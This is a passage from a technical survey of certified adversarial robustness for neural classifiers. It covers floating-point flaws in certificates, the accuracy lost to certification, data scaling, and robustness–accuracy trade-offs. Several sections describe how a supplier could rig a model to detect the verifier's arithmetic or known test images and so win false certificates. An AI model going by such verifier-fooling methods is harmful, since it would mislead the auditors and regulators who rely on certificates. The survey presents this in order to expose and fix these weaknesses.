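Other kinds of certifier have the same weakness. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius. For linear classifiers an exact formula gives the radius, so the search should find none, but on random linear classifiers with many inputs it succeeded about half the time. Part of this came from rounding in the measured size of the perturbation. With a guaranteed upper bound on that size, the rate was about 5%. For an ordinary MNIST network, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly confirmed 1,531 of the 9,671 radii at which Jin and colleagues had already found an adversarial example.

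Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius isn't a reliable fix, because the error depends on the model and the data. In one constructed example, the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This method reduced the success rate on the random linear classifiers to zero.

Smoothing can fail by a wide margin, quite apart from its small chance of a sampling error. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a base classifier that reads a single pixel value x and returns class 1 if

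(x − a) + a = x

holds in floating-point arithmetic, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic this is always true. In floating point, practically all noisy copies of a pass the test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the vote certifies class 1 within 1.26 of a. Yet the smoothed classifier gives the input 0, only 0.82 away, the other class.

The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between noisy copies of nearby inputs. In floating point, adding noise to two different numbers can produce largely different sets of results, so a classifier can detect which input the copies came from. Voráček and Hein used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They also developed a sound procedure for images, whose pixel values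 come in fixed steps. It needs almost no extra computation, and for the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual method.

### Who supplies the model

Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not protect against every trick of this kind. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers check the theoretical network rather than the deployed one. A deployed network's output depends on the number format and on the order of additions, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a few neurons can detect the format. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such signals to change their predictions only in a chosen environment, and every verifier the team tested was misled.

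The security risk from rounding depends on who supplies the model. Murray's search found no false certificates at ordinary radii for honestly trained networks, so rounding poses little risk to a team that trains and runs its own model. A buyer or regulator who receives the weights from someone else faces more risk, because the supplier could have rigged the model. Voráček and Hein expect certification agencies to evaluate robustness under the European AI Act, and they describe how a company could cheat by using a rigged classifier near the known test images and a normal network everywhere else.

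### What a sound certificate leaves open

A valid certificate may still apply to a wrong prediction. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with two classes, the real-arithmetic check in Murray's study certified 82.88% of the test inputs at a radius of 0.1, but certified accuracy was 62.69%. About one input in five was therefore certified with the wrong label.

A certificate guarantees nothing outside its radius. A LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. Images certified only at a smaller radius may still be robust at a larger one, but this has not been proved.

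Many changes that people would barely notice or could easily ignore lie far outside these balls. Raising one color value of a single pixel from zero to full brightness has an ℓ2 length of 1, about seven times the usual radius of 36/255. A white sticker covering 5 × 5 black pixels has a length of about 8.7. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, for a length of about 55. Small rotations and changes in camera angle also move edges across pixels, so they can have a large ℓ2 length.

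A different threat model (the set of changes the attacker may make) can cover some of these cases. Lee and colleagues certify against arbitrary changes to a limited number of pixels, which suits small stickers better. Voráček and Hein mention work on balls based on perceptual similarity and on Wasserstein balls, which are based on how far brightness has to move across the image. Shifting an image by one pixel is a small change in Wasserstein distance, even when it changes the value of every pixel.

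### Text and image segmentation

The margin rule also works outside image classification, because it needs only a distance between inputs and a bound on how fast the scores change with that distance. Brau and colleagues explain that the text certificates of Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) count edits using an extension of the Levenshtein distance. Adding a letter at the start of a sentence is a single edit, but it shifts every later letter, so the change can be large under an ordinary norm.

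Edits come in whole numbers, so a certified radius of 2.7 would cover any two edits. But the number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. One substitution turns "now" into "not", while a harmless rewording may need dozens of edits.

Thomas Massena and colleagues (2026) apply Lipschitz networks to image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, for instance to outline an organ in a medical scan. The perturbation must still stay within a norm ball, but the margin rule applies to each pixel separately. A Lipschitz bound on the whole output also limits how many labels one perturbation can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network, changing the label of a pixel with margin m requires moving that pixel's scores by at least m/√2, and the squares of these movements sum to at most ε² over all pixels. With ε = 1, an attacker can therefore relabel at most eight pixels that each have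 a margin of 0.5.

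## What certifiability costs in accuracy

Networks built to be certified usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. The gap depends on the dataset, the norm, the radius and the type of guarantee.

### The families side by side

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained an ordinary convolutional network to 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table compares this figure with the ℓ2 results Hu and colleagues collected in their LipNeXt paper. Each certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass.

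| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2024 | – | 94% | – | – |
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 2021 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 2022 | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
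| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 2024 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 2025 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 2026 | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 2026 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

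For networks trained without generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 12 points between 2021 and 2026, and clean accuracy rose by 10. Among these networks, AOL and SLL still have higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than LipNeXt, but much lower clean accuracy. The SLL figures are uncertain because Hu and colleagues reported 65.8% and 51.3% for the same network in 2024.

Smoothing does better on this dataset. Salman and colleagues certified 73% of the test images at a radius of 0.25 without extra data. LipNeXt certifies that many only at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), and 58.8% at 72/255 (0.28). But each smoothed certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network and has a small chance of being false.

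On ImageNet the gap is wider. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%.

| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1 | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 1 | deterministic |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | deterministic |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 26 million | 57% | 37% | 100,000 | probabilistic |
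| Smoothing with diffusion denoising | 2022 | – | – | 52.4% | 10,000 | probabilistic |
| Smoothing with adaptive noise | 2025 | – | 74.0% | 48.0% | at least 10,000 | probabilistic |

LipNeXt's version for the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) has the same clean accuracy as the smoothed ResNet-50, 57%. It certifies 41.2% of the images at that radius, while the smoothed network certifies 46% at 0.5. Hu and colleagues note that tests of smoothing usually cover only about 1% of the ImageNet validation images because they take so long. The standard error with 500 images is still only about two points, though. They also note that nobody has shown the gap to be a fundamental limit of deterministic certification.

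In ℓ∞ at 8/255, distance networks lead and smoothing comes near the bottom.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certification per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation, Wong and colleagues | 2018 | 28.67% | 21.78% | dual bound | deterministic |
| Interval training, retuned | 2026 | 50.98% | 35.35% | search, up to 1,000 seconds | deterministic |
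| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 54.18% | 35.27% | search, up to 1,000 seconds | deterministic |
| De Palma | 2026 | 55.18% | 35.05% | branch-and-bound search | deterministic |
| SortNet | 2022 | 54.84% | 40.39% | one forward pass | deterministic |
| SortNet, generated images | 2023 | 54.75% | 41.78% | one forward pass | deterministic |
| Smoothing, converted from ℓ2 | 2019 | – | at most 25% | 100,000 runs | probabilistic |

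Apart from the 2018 network, clean accuracy is between 51% and 55%, about 40 points below the ordinary network's. Monotone networks have no comparable figures, because their guarantee covers additions of any size instead of changes within a fixed distance. In the malware and spam comparisons described earlier, they lost between 0.3 and 24.4 points, depending on the model and the measure.

### Where the points go

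Some of this loss comes from the network and some from the proof. The Cayley network of 2021 shows how to separate them. Over five training runs, it averaged 75.33% clean accuracy, 65.13% under AutoAttack and 59.16% certified accuracy at 36/255. It therefore certifies 34.84 points less than the 94% that an ordinary network classifies correctly, and the difference divides as follows:

- **Clean accuracy given up:** 94 − 75.33 = 18.67 points.
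- **Lost to real attacks:** 75.33 − 65.13 = 10.20 points.
- **Correct under attack but not certified:** 65.13 − 59.16 = 5.97 points.

The looseness of the Lipschitz bound accounts for at most the 5.97 points, and perhaps for none of them. Some of these images may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, and even a perfect verifier could not certify those. For the same reason, the network loses at least 10.20 points to perturbations, and possibly more.

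The same calculation gives very different results for two networks from earlier sections, the MTL-IBP network from CTBENCH and the adversarially trained network that De Palma tried to verify.

| Network | Clean accuracy given up | Lost to attacks | Correct under attack, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, ℓ2 36/255 | 18.7 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| MTL-IBP, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 5.8 | 15.0 | 72.1 |

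(De Palma's certified accuracy comes from the first 500 test images, so the 72.1 is approximate.) The adversarially trained network keeps most of its clean accuracy, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about its robustness. Training for certificates nearly closes the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the network lost little clean accuracy to become certifiable.

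The loss in accuracy is clearer when the best networks of each kind are compared. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 with adversarial training, 32 points above SortNet's best certified accuracy. The comparison is somewhat biased toward adversarial training, since a stronger attack could lower the 74%, and the network trained on 300 million generated images, compared with at most ten million for SortNet.

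### Expressive power

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that a small Lipschitz constant does not prevent a network from drawing a complicated decision boundary. Dividing the scores of any ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same predictions, because the division doesn't change which score is highest. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which a network can only memorize.

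Dividing by L also shrinks the margins, so this argument applies to clean accuracy but doesn't settle whether the certificates can be large. Prach and Lampert tested that directly by training two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without the usual random crops and flips and with a loss that aimed for a radius of 1. Both fitted the training images robustly, and the fully connected one certified nearly all of them even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

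Hu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Lipschitz networks tended to underfit. LiResNet could not fit even the CIFAR-10 training set, so they tried to add capacity. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement, since Prach and Lampert report that robust overfitting takes many epochs. The later LipNeXt results are consistent with both findings. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network beyond a certain size lowered certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images, which suggests overfitting. On ImageNet, which has far more images, wider networks kept improving, so capacity was still a limit.

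For some other designs, such as weighted sums in ℓ∞ and monotone malware detectors, expressive power is a real obstacle.

### The loss function

Béthune and colleagues blame the loss for much of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. For two classes, let m be the score in favor of the correct class, negative if the prediction is wrong. Cross-entropy with a scale factor τ is

ln(1 + e^(−τm)).

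When τ is large, the loss is close to zero for every example that is clearly on the right side, and training concentrates on the mistakes. When τ is small, the loss is nearly the straight line ln 2 − τm/2, so every example counts equally and training raises the average of m even if some examples end up on the wrong side. In an ordinary network, training can make the weights larger, which has the same effect as raising τ. The Lipschitz bound prevents this in a 1-Lipschitz network, so the usual setting τ = 1 may suit it badly.

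An example with four groups of points on a line shows the conflict. Class A has 90% of its points at 0 and 10% at 3. Class B has 80% at 2 and 20% at 5. Among 1-Lipschitz scores, −x gives the largest difference between the two classes' averages, 2.3, but even the best threshold on −x misclassifies A's points at 3. A score that falls between x = 0 and x = 2, rises between 2 and 3, and falls again between 3 and 5, always with slope 1 or −1, separates the classes perfectly, but its difference in averages is only 2.1. Béthune and colleagues prove that maximizing this difference can give an error arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes don't overlap.

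A 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its loss was tuned for accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained a single architecture with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0, the overall size of the scores does not affect the loss, so training does not favor wider margins, and the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% certified accuracy. At t = 1/10, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

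No value of t gave good results on both measures. The loss determines where a network falls on the trade-off, as the offset does in AOL networks, but it doesn't explain why the trade-off exists.

### Too few images

Prach and Lampert's own explanation is that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. They prove this with an artificial task whose inputs have 23 coordinates when the training set is the size of CIFAR-10's. Each of the first 22 coordinates is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label, also 1 or −1, to each of their 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

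An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly from the sign of the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of length δ, so a robust classifier has to use the rule that determines the label from the signs of the other 22 coordinates. A classifier that applies this rule stays correct under attack, since no change shorter than 1 can flip any of those signs. But the 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the sign combinations, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore below 51%.

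CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on only selected components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
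| Last 2,560 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and last 2,560 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 components account for only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of the images from them alone. A small perturbation can overwrite these components, so the certified network's accuracy from them stays at about chance.

Prach and Lampert then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that the total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy, while more computation on the same data helped much less. If gains of five points per doubling continued, going from 62% to 94% would take six or seven doublings, or roughly four million images, but the gains shrink as accuracy rises. They also estimated that a nearest-neighbor classifier would need at least 10³¹ images before a typical test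 image had a training image within a distance of about 1.

Network design and size also limit certified accuracy. LipNeXt, trained on the same 50,000 images, certifies 73.2%, 11 points more than Prach and Lampert's network. By their rule, doubling the training data twice would add less than that.

### What generated images add

Researchers use diffusion models to generate extra CIFAR-10 training images because collecting millions of real ones is impractical. With generated images, Hu and colleagues' LiResNet with dense layers reached 87.0% clean and 78.1% certified accuracy, compared with 81.0% and 69.8% without the generated images. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but Hu and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other photographs to discard the 20% of generated images that least matched their intended class. The training data therefore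 contains some outside information, as does LipNeXt's, which includes the same images.

Altstidl and colleagues used no such filter and found smaller gains. At 36/255, the certified accuracy of their largest LOT network rose from 64.39% to 69.05%, and that of their largest LiResNet rose from 65.21% to 68.12%. Networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy gained more, which is expected if the added images reduce overfitting. Removing dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% on the original data but raised its best result with generated images from 41.32% to 41.78%, which is further evidence that the images reduce overfitting.

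In the 2023 results of Altstidl and colleagues, the LOT network's certified accuracy was 68.93% with one million generated images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. Brau and colleagues describe certified accuracy as rising steadily with the number of generated images, but these results don't show that. Going from 50,000 images to a million is more than four doublings, which would add about 20 points if the generated images were as useful as new photographs. The actual gain was between four and five points, about what one doubling of photographs would add. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 images can vary what those images contain but has no other source of information about the classes.

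Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training, which provides no certificates. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the fitted law predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their 74% network took a little over 10²¹. No similar law exists for certified training, so these figures can't be carried over to it directly.

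### Is the conflict in the task?

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness and accuracy can conflict regardless of the model or the amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* states a similar result, in which accuracy comes from many weak features that a robust classifier has to ignore. For example, suppose one feature of size 1 agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 others are random numbers with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.05 in the direction of the label. Averaging the weak features almost always gives the right label. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 can move the weak features' means to zero. Only the strong feature is then informative, so no classifier can be right more than 95% of the time under this attack.

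Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that "robustness is not inherently at odds with accuracy" (quoted by Béthune and colleagues). Their evidence was that the classes in real image datasets are well separated. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ balls of radius 8/255 around training images from different classes don't come close to overlapping. Prach and Lampert add that people recognize such images accurately and aren't misled by small changes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist.

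Separation between the available images shows that some function labels all the balls around them consistently, but not that this function can be learned or that its labels are right everywhere in the balls. Where classes overlap, certified accuracy has a ceiling, which *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates from the Bayes error, the error of the best possible classifier. In one experiment, certified training reached 84.24% certified accuracy, about 1.5 points below the ceiling.

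Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify photographs that AutoAttack had altered at 8/255 to fool their best network. In this small study, they estimated human accuracy at about 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer looked like its original class. About ten points of the accuracy loss at that radius may therefore be inherent in the task. The usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows only much smaller changes, which a person can hardly see, so a change in how the images look to people is unlikely to explain why the best network trained on the original images fails to certify 27% of them.
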